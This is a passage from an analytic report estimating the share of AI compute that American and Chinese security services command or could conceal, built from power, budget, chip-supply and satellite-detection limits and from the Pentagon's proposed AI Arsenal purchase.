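In June 2026 China submitted LineShine to the list, where it immediately ranked first. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that it was surprising that China had submitted the machine, but not that it was so fast. LineShine uses Chinese processors, so its owners had less to lose from American export controls than the owners of a machine full of NVIDIA chips would. China may still be keeping machines with NVIDIA chips off the list.

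LineShine also shows how large an unlisted machine can be. It did not appear in TOP500, the best-known public ranking, until its owners submitted it. TOP500 lists its power draw as 42.2 megawatts, enough for about 30,000 H100s, and Meuer and colleagues date it to 2025.

### Electricity

A site can't run more chips than its power supply allows. Since a data centre draws about twice its chips' rated power, by Epoch AI's estimate, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, and a megawatt supports about 700 of them:

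*largest number of H100s at a site = power supply in kilowatts ÷ 1.4*

In a 2012 *Wired* article, James Bamford put the power demand of the NSA's Utah data centre at 65 megawatts, supplied by its own substation. That much power would support about 46,000 H100s, slightly more than El Capitan's capacity. Press reports in 2013 gave a figure of 60 megawatts for another NSA computing centre, at Fort Meade in Maryland, which would be enough for about 43,000 H100s.

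These are upper limits because neither site can be using all its electricity for AI chips. The Utah centre opened to store and search intercepted communications, so disks and ordinary processors probably use much of its power. Operators also keep some capacity spare. If a quarter of its power went to AI, the Utah site could run about 12,000 H100s.

The main weakness is that newer chips do more work per watt. In a study of how large a national AI project could get, Epoch AI extrapolated this trend and estimated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts. That is about 3,600 H100e per megawatt, five times as many as actual H100s would provide.

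| Use of the Utah site's 65 megawatts | H100 chips, H100e | Chips as efficient as Epoch AI's extrapolation, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All for AI chips and their overheads | 46,000 | 240,000 |
| A quarter for AI | 12,000 | 59,000 |

The NSA could therefore increase its AI capacity several times over without a new power line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the computing capacity a site's power supply can support doubles roughly every 18 months, provided the owner keeps replacing the chips.

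This limit also applies only to sites whose power supply is known, and a government could generate its own electricity off the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A 150-megawatt reactor could run more than 100,000 H100s, though this would be an expensive way to hide their electricity use.

### Money

An agency also can't buy more chips than it can pay for:

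*largest number of H100s = money available ÷ installed cost of one H100*

The cost estimate for xAI's Colossus works out to $35,000 per chip. The two American intelligence budgets for fiscal 2024 total $106.3 billion. At that price, they would buy about 3 million H100s if the agencies spent nothing on staff, satellites or anything else. This ceiling is too high to be useful without a guess about how much of the money could go to AI hardware.

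A leaked budget for fiscal 2013 gave the NSA about a fifth of the money for national intelligence. If its share was the same in 2024, the agency had about $15 billion. Spending a tenth of that each year would buy about 44,000 H100s a year, so in three years the agency could accumulate about 130,000, or three times El Capitan's capacity.

A tenth is probably too high, because the NSA also has to pay for a very large staff and a worldwide network of listening stations. Its ten-year computing contract with HPE averages $200 million a year, which would buy fewer than 6,000 H100s a year even if HPE spent all of it on chips. The NSA may have other, undisclosed contracts, so the HPE deal doesn't set an upper limit.

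Very large secret holdings are much harder to fit into the budget. A million H100s would cost $35 billion, a third of what the United States spent on intelligence in fiscal 2024. Agencies could spread the cost over several years, but they would still have to cut other programmes or persuade Congress to give them more. The Pentagon publicly requested $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal, which suggests that even a much larger department can't easily find such a sum in its existing budgets.

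The limit loosens as computing gets cheaper. If a Blackwell chip costs $50,000 installed and provides 2.5 H100e, each H100e costs $20,000, and the same money buys 75% more capacity. Secret military programmes outside the two intelligence totals could also pay for chips.

Construction budgets also limit how much can be hidden. Congress approves military building projects individually, and the Utah data centre was public knowledge before it opened because it cost more than $1 billion and needed contractors. A new site of that size would be hard to keep out of the public record. But an agency can refit an old building or put its machines in a contractor's data centre, so it could have bought many chips even if its construction budget is small.

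None of this works well for China. Its government publishes a single total for defence, which many foreign analysts think is too low, and no budget for the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency.

### Chip supply

A hidden cluster has to contain chips that somebody made and sold. If researchers know how many AI chips exist and who owns most of them, the remainder is an upper limit on what anyone could be hiding:

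*hidden holdings ≤ AI chips sold − AI chips with identified owners*

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this subtraction with Epoch AI's ownership estimates for the end of 2025. The paper gives its figures as numbers of chips, but they match Epoch AI's totals in H100e. Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million were with other owners.

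Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The million is a judgement, since they don't list the owners that would account for the rest.

The estimate for the United States starts with the 3.36 million H100e with other owners. Smugglers took some of these chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled, which leaves about 2.7 million. Known public research machines in the United States and Europe account for less than 200,000 of that. Neoclouds and ordinary businesses in many countries must own most of the rest, but without a list of them, the most the United States could be hiding is about 2.7 million H100e.

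The subtraction could easily miss a large secret cluster. An error of 1% in the total is about 200,000 H100e, more than all the large public research machines in the United States combined. The result is therefore useful only as an upper limit, and a large remainder is not evidence that a secret stock exists.

Someone with access to companies' sales records could find much more of this compute than the public can. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) argue that even classified programmes probably got their chips through channels traceable at some point. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) would also ask the suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment. This is a good argument about what treaty inspectors could find, but the public doesn't have those records,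 and a supplier to an intelligence agency may have promised to keep them secret.

For China the method has three further problems:

- Epoch AI counts Chinese customers as a group, so there are few identified owners to subtract. The three state telecoms companies had between 93,000 and 185,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which still leaves more than 900,000.
- Smuggled chips add between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, on Epoch AI's 90% confidence range. Its median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000, and the buyers have every reason not to identify themselves.
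- Chinese factories can supply the state without any foreign company recording a sale. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output, but its description of the Chinese total names only Huawei, NVIDIA and AMD chips. The MetaX chips in China Telecom's newly listed machine may therefore be missing from it.

Adding the smuggled chips and subtracting the telecoms companies' holdings gives a ceiling of 1.2 million to 2.6 million H100e, which is most of the AI compute in China. The ceiling also becomes less reliable as Chinese manufacturers other than Huawei increase production.

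### Satellite images and permits

Large data centres are easy to see from above. Epoch AI finds them through news reports and satellite images, then estimates each site's power and computing capacity from building permits, company documents and further images. Cooling equipment is the most useful clue because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that permits and company publications aren't enough by themselves and that images provide an independent check.

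Epoch AI's project had found sites with only about 15% of the world's AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It was looking for the largest sites, so the other 85% were not necessarily well hidden. Epoch AI warned, as quoted by 404 Media, that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing and could together hold a lot of compute. The NSA's Utah centre would be below that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest reliably detectable site at about 10 megawatts. They base this on an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the only four below that size. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

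The threshold exists because larger clusters need more conspicuous cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building with a row of them stands out. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

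Satellites detect the equipment that removes heat, so the amount of compute that can escape notice depends on how efficient the chips are:

*largest site likely to escape notice = detection threshold in megawatts × H100e per megawatt*

A site drawing just under 10 megawatts could hold about 7,000 H100s. If its chips were as efficient as those in Epoch AI's extrapolation, it could hold the equivalent of about 36,000 H100s, not much less than El Capitan. A government could also build several such sites, although each would need staff, guards and network connections.

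Satellites are little use in the United States for a different reason. The largest intelligence data centres are on known government sites. Public satellite images of the Utah centre show a large data centre with a lot of cooling, but they don't show whether the machines inside are GPUs or disks. Permits don't show this either. A federal agency building on its own land generally doesn't need a local building permit. It may need a state air-quality permit for its backup generators, but that would only give another estimate of the site's power.

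### Sites built to avoid detection

All these detection estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider deliberate concealment:

| Capacity of site, H100e | If nobody hides it | If a government hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection |
| 1,000 | Hard to distinguish from other buildings | Harder still |
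| 100 | Nothing distinctive outside | Harder still |

Conclusions about concealment are very uncertain. A government's best way to hide a data centre may be to make it look like something else. Electricity records could reveal a building that uses the same large amount of power day and night, but bitcoin mines do that too. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

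Data centres could also be hidden underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers sites in mines or excavated caverns, with their own power supply and with construction disguised as mining. Scher and Thiergart note that some methods of detecting underground construction can't show whether it is a data centre. A large site would need power lines that satellites can see, unless it generated its own electricity. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried transmission lines.

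The 2026 study, which is mainly about data centres on the seabed, finds that a secret underwater site with 100,000 H100e is technically feasible, but only in demanding and unusual conditions. Satellites would probably detect the construction. Once the site was running, its heat would be detectable only in very shallow or calm water, though sound or visits by maintenance ships might reveal the site. An underground site would be easier to maintain and to disguise during construction, but might be easier to find once finished.

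People are probably a bigger risk to a secret site than satellites. Builders, engineers and suppliers have to know something about it, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to detect secret AI projects. Small sites are safer from leaks because they employ fewer people, and they are also harder to spot by satellite.

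These studies examine whether governments could enforce an AI treaty on each other, so they consider inspections and secret intelligence that the public doesn't have. The CIA and China's intelligence services may each know about a large military cluster in the other's country that appears in no public estimate.

### The tightest limit in each country

| Limit | United States, H100e | China, H100e |
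|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 46,000 to 240,000 at the Utah site | No security-service site with a documented power supply |
| Money | About 130,000 in three years, if the NSA spends a tenth of its budget on AI hardware | No usable budget |
| Chip supply | 2.7 million | 1.2 to 2.6 million |
| Imagery | 7,000 to 36,000 at each site that escapes notice | The same |

Money is the tightest limit on the total that American intelligence agencies could be hiding. If the other agencies together bought as much as the NSA, the total would be about 260,000 H100e, which is six times El Capitan's capacity but a tenth of what the chip supply would allow. This figure depends on a guess about how much the agencies spend on AI hardware, and if they spent twice that, they could have about 520,000. Electricity is a firmer limit for a known site such as Utah, but it can't rule out machines elsewhere.

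For China, chip supply sets the tightest limit on total hidden compute, mainly because American export controls have kept the country's stock of AI chips fairly small. That limit is still very loose, since the security services could own most of the stock without exceeding it. Satellite images may set a much tighter limit on the size of any single hidden cluster, because a site with several hundred thousand H100e would be very hard to build unnoticed, but they can't limit the combined capacity of many smaller sites.

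## Estimating the share under security-service command

American security services probably command about 0.3% of the AI compute in the United States. The share could be anywhere from 0.03% to about 2.4%, mainly because the public doesn't know how many chips the intelligence agencies own. The same method gives a range of 0.2% to 22% for China, which is too wide for a single figure to mean much.

### The formula

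*share = (sum of each holding × its weight + allowance for hidden holdings) ÷ national capacity*

Each holding is measured in H100e and weighted by the figure given earlier for its type of machine. Hidden holdings count in full because the agencies run most of those machines for themselves.

The known American holdings fall into three groups. The armed forces have disclosed about 1,000 H100e. El Capitan and Venado, which do classified work for the weapons laboratories, have about 47,000. Open science and university machines have about 88,000, including smaller ones such as Perlmutter. These figures exclude Equinox and Solstice because neither appears to be in use yet.

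The hidden allowance is a guess based on assumed spending. The high case is the earlier figure of 260,000 H100e, which assumes that the NSA spends a tenth of its budget on AI hardware for three years and that the other intelligence agencies together buy as much. The middle case, about 50,000, lowers that share to 2%. The low case, 5,000, assumes that the agencies rent nearly everything. The allowance also has to cover the GPU clusters that the Pentagon has mentioned but never listed.

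### How much AI compute the United States has

The estimate starts from the world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about a quarter of that, or roughly 5 million H100e. Both numbers come from the same model of chip sales, so Google's figure is not an independent check on the total. Most of Google's capacity is in its own TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e.

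The 20 million figure is already far out of date. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million was added that year. Epoch AI expected spending to grow by about 70% again in 2026, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply 2.2 times as much new compute as in 2025, or about 29 million H100e, for a total of roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's own rough forecast is that capacity will double or triple in 2026, to between 40 and 60 million.

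Some of those chips are not running yet. If chips start running three months after their sale, about 80% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was running then. With a six-month delay, about 60% was. The shorter delay seems more likely, because CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. But the delay could be longer than the installation time, because a manufacturer may record a sale before the cloud company has received the chips.

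The hardest step is working out how much of this compute is in the United States. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world total, and CoreWeave and xAI bring the American companies' share to about 78%. These companies keep an unknown number of their chips abroad, so counting them all as domestic makes the denominator too big, which understates the security services' share.

If a fifth of the American companies' chips are abroad, the rest make up 62% of the world total. Smaller owners in many countries hold another 17%, and if half of those chips are in the United States, the country has about 70% of the world's chips. Its share would be about 85% if the American companies had no chips abroad, and about 55% if they had two-fifths abroad. The 70% estimate fits reasonably well with the survey by Pilz and colleagues, which sorted machines by location and found about 75% of their performance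 in the United States in March 2025.

| Denominator | Low share | Middle | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2026, H100e | 60 million | 50 million | 40 million |
| Fraction running | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Fraction in the United States | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Running in the United States, H100e | 41 million | 28 million | 13 million |

### The American estimate

The low case uses whichever value of each input makes the share smallest, and the high case uses whichever makes it largest. The middle weights are halfway between the low and high weights.

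| Part of the estimate, H100e | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed military machines (1,000) | × 0.8 = 800 | × 0.9 = 900 | × 1 = 1,000 |
| El Capitan and Venado (47,000) | × 0.1 = 4,700 | × 0.5 = 23,500 | × 0.9 = 42,300 |
| Open science and university machines (88,000) | × 0 = 0 | × 0.05 = 4,400 | × 0.1 = 8,800 |
| Hidden holdings | 5,000 | 50,000 | 260,000 |
| Total under security-service command | 10,500 | 78,800 | 312,100 |
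| National capacity | 41 million | 28 million | 13 million |
| Share | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.4% |

In the middle case, the government owns about 186,000 H100e, or 0.7% of national capacity, and its security services command somewhat less than half of that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than 20 times what the security services command in this case.

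The inputs are quite unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so the true share is probably well inside the range. Epoch AI handles this in its own estimates by drawing random values for all the uncertain inputs many times and reporting the middle 90% of the results. Doing the same here would require inventing probabilities for the hidden holdings, and the result would look more precise than it is.

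The 2.4% isn't a strict maximum either, because it assumes that the agencies paid $35,000 per H100e. At $20,000, the same money would buy about 455,000 H100e, and the share would be 3.8%.

To command 5% of the middle-case capacity, the security services would need 1.4 million H100e, about 1.3 million more than in the middle case. At $20,000 per H100e, the extra capacity would cost around $26 billion, a quarter of US intelligence spending in fiscal 2024. The agencies could spread the cost over several years, but total capacity would keep growing in the meantime. A share below 1% therefore seems likely, and one above 5% would need a secret programme nearly as expensive as AI Arsenal.

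### Correcting a survey for uneven coverage

Someone could also start from the public share that Pilz and colleagues found in their dataset, about 15%. That figure looks very different from 0.3%, partly because it covers the whole world, includes universities and measures ownership instead of command. But it also needs a correction, because the dataset records public and private machines unevenly:

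*true public share = observed public share × overall coverage ÷ coverage of public machines*

In a hypothetical world with 1,000 units of AI compute, a dataset that records 150 of them has 15% overall coverage. If 15% of the recorded compute is public, the dataset contains 22.5 public units. The actual amount of public compute is then 37.5 units, or 3.75% of the world total, if the dataset records 60% of it, and 225 units, or 22.5%, if the dataset records only 10%.

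| Coverage of public machines | True public share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 3.75% |
| 100% | 2.25% |

These figures assume overall coverage of 15%, the midpoint of Pilz and colleagues' estimate of 10–20%. If coverage of public machines is 60%, the full 10–20% range would give a true share of 2.5% to 5%.

The lower rows of the table are much more plausible for research laboratories. Aurora, El Capitan and Frontier were running by March 2025 and together have about 105,000 H100e, which is 12% of the 850,000 H100e in the dataset's American machines. If the dataset covered 15% of the country's compute, the real total was about 5.7 million H100e, and the three machines were less than 2% of it. The dataset is very unlikely to omit the largest laboratory machines, so its public share is high mostly because it omits so many private ones.

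The correction fails for intelligence agencies. If a dataset contains none of their machines, its coverage of them is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Their holdings therefore need a separate allowance.

### What AI Arsenal would change

AI Arsenal could change the American estimate more than any other known plan. If half of the $29.5 billion that the Department of War requested were spent on chips at about $35,000 each, the cost at Colossus, it would buy about 420,000 H100s. That is more than five times what the security services command in the middle case.

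Newer chips should be cheaper for the same capacity. The price of Colossus's hardware dates from about 2024. Two years of 30% improvement would lower it to about $20,700 per H100e.

| Price assumption | Cost per H100e | H100e for $14.75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, unchanged | $35,000 | 421,000 |
| Colossus, with two years of improvement | $20,700 | 712,000 |
| Blackwell chips at an assumed $50,000 each | $20,000 | 738,000 |
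| The Navy school's donated rack, valued at $15 million | $83,000 | 177,000 |

The two middle rows are probably the most realistic, and about 700,000 H100e is a reasonable working figure. A check that doesn't rely on a chip price gives nearly 900,000. The request is about 3% of annual AI capital spending, which was approaching $1 trillion in 2026 (including buildings), and about 29 million H100e were added that year. fedfm's *FY 2027 Department of War Budget*, an unofficial analysis, estimates that the Pentagon's whole $46 billion request for sovereign AI would buy hundreds of thousands of H100- or Blackwell-class chips. That is compatible with 700,000 H100e, which is equivalent to 280,000 Blackwells, although part of the $46 billion is for hardware that contractors would own.

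However, prices might not have followed the trend. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. A late and very large order in such a market could be expensive, even for a government.

Seven hundred thousand H100e would be slightly more than SpaceX's AI business was using at the end of 2025. If the chips were as efficient as those in Epoch AI's extrapolation for a national AI project, they would need about 200 megawatts, equal to two of the smallest national centres the Pentagon has planned. That would be enormous for a military project, but a single AI company may spend as much on one supplier in a year as AI Arsenal would spend on chips in total. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's original Colossus data centre and part of its second one.

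If American companies take 78% of the new compute in 2026, they will add about 23 million H100e that year. At that rate, they would add as much as an order of 700,000 H100e in 11 days, and as much as the older calculation's 420,000 in about a week.

The effect on the share depends heavily on when the machines start running. The table assumes that the armed forces could direct 90% of the 700,000 H100e, and starts from the middle estimate of 28 million H100e in the country at the end of 2026.

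| Yearly growth in American capacity | AI Arsenal's share if running by the end of 2027 | If running by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| None | 2.2% | 2.2% |

At the recent rate of growth, a one-year delay would cut the share by more than half. The Pentagon could get about 30% more computing for its money by buying a year later, but that would be far too little to offset the drop. A slowdown in private spending would help the Pentagon more. Epoch AI thinks AI companies can't keep up their present growth for many years unless AI greatly speeds up growth in the whole economy, and it says rapid spending growth isn't guaranteed after 2026.

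Keeping the share would be harder than reaching it. If the Office of the Secretary of Defense spent its entire planned ordinary procurement budget for 2028 to 2031 on chips at $20,000 per H100e, it would get about 60,000 H100e, less than a tenth of the first purchase. The fedfm analysis also forecasts that power, cooling and maintenance will need separate funding from fiscal 2029.

Congress may provide much less, or nothing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's spending bill, lists $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters within the nearly $69 billion moved into the ordinary budget. If AI Arsenal got its proportional share, nearly $6 billion, and spent half on chips, it would buy about 140,000 H100e. That would still more than double the total in the middle case.

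The public may not find out how many chips any money buys. When Congress used reconciliation to fund defence in 2025, it funded some broad purposes without the usual explanation linking the money to budget lines, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* puts AI Arsenal in a $102.5 billion "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" category. If Congress approved a single sum for that category, outsiders would have to wait for contracts or construction to see how much went to AI chips.

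### Trying the same formula on China

The estimate for China is for the end of 2025, because there is no later figure for the country's AI chips. Adding Epoch AI's estimates of official sales and smuggling gives a central estimate of about 1.8 million H100e for Chinese capacity, with a range of 1.4 to 2.7 million.

The three state telecoms companies had 93,000 to 185,000 H100e at that date. Their reported capacity had grown by about a quarter by June 2026, but dividing the June figure by a December total would overstate their share. The estimate gives their capacity a weight of 0 to 0.3. The army's published purchases of AI chips are too small to affect the result.

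There is no usable budget for the Chinese security services, so one crude way to allow for their hidden holdings is to use the American figures of 5,000, 50,000 and 260,000 H100e. This assumes that China's services secretly own as much compute as America's. They may own less, because export controls make chips scarce in China, or more, because their government can direct Chinese-made chips to them.

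| Treatment of the state telecoms companies | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.2% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Counted with weights of 0, 0.15 and 0.3 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 22% |
| Counted in full | 3.6% | 11% | 32% |

Counting all of the telecoms companies' compute nearly quadruples the middle estimate. That would be right only if the security services could take over every machine on their own authority. The higher figure is a better estimate of how much compute the party's leaders could redirect if they overruled the companies' managers.

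The middle estimate for China, 4.0%, is more than ten times the American one, but this is very weak evidence that Chinese security services command a larger share. The gap comes mainly from dividing similar guesses about secret holdings by very different national totals. The estimates are also for different dates. The same estimated American holdings would have been about 0.7% of the national total at the end of 2025, when the country had far fewer chips.

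No single figure for China is defensible. The 4.0% assumes that China's services have a hidden stock as large as the one guessed for the United States, and it would badly mislead readers if quoted without that assumption. The telecoms companies' own share of national compute, about 8% on the middle figures, is better supported, but it measures state ownership rather than security-service command. For the United States, 0.3% is defensible as a central estimate if the range is given with it.

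### Which inputs matter most

Changing one American input at a time, while keeping the others at their middle values, shows where the uncertainty comes from.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting American share |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden holdings | 5,000 to 260,000 H100e | 0.12% to 1.03% |
| Weight for El Capitan and Venado | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.21% to 0.35% |
| Fraction of the world's AI compute in the United States | 85% to 55% | 0.23% to 0.36% |
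| AI compute sold worldwide | 60 to 40 million H100e | 0.23% to 0.35% |
| Fraction of sold chips running | 80% to 60% | 0.28% to 0.38% |
| Weight for open science and university machines | 0 to 0.1 | 0.27% to 0.30% |
| Weight for disclosed military machines | 0.8 to 1 | 0.28% either way |

Hidden holdings affect the estimate more than all the other inputs combined. The next four inputs have fairly similar effects, so their exact order isn't important. The weight for open science machines hardly matters now, but it would if the Energy Department came to own Solstice. Raising that weight from zero to 0.05 would then add 42,000 of Solstice's planned 840,000 H100e to the total, more than El Capitan and Venado add in the middle case.

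In China, hidden holdings again have the largest effect, moving the middle estimate between 1.5% and 16%. The weight given to the telecoms companies has the second largest effect. Varying that weight from 0 to 0.3 gives shares of 2.8% to 5.2%, and a weight of 1 gives 11%. Smuggling has the third largest effect. More smuggled chips mean a larger national total, and the range of smuggling estimates gives shares of 2.6% to 5.0%.

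The most useful disclosure would be the total AI compute owned by American intelligence agencies and armed forces. The government could publish this figure yearly, as it does for intelligence spending. Rivals could learn little about any particular site or programme from a single combined total, although officials might worry about what they could infer from a sudden increase.

If that disclosure showed that the hidden holdings totaled 50,000 H100e, the American range would narrow from 0.03–2.4% to about 0.14–0.8%. The highest estimate would then be about six times the lowest, compared with about 90 times now. Knowing the country's total AI compute exactly would help much less. If that total were 28 million H100e and everything else stayed uncertain, the range would be 0.04–1.1%.

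This estimate lacks data on how much of the time on the weapons laboratories' El Capitan and Venado supercomputers goes to work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. That figure would settle much of the argument over how much weight to give the laboratories, although a military service or agency might be able to direct more time than it normally uses.

For China, the first step would be to divide the country's chips among their buyers, which Epoch AI has left for future work. Separating private companies, telecoms companies and other state buyers would at least lower the upper limit on what the security services could own. It would probably not identify the army's purchases, because a military buyer can use a dealer, and only a leak or an inspection seems likely to reveal those.
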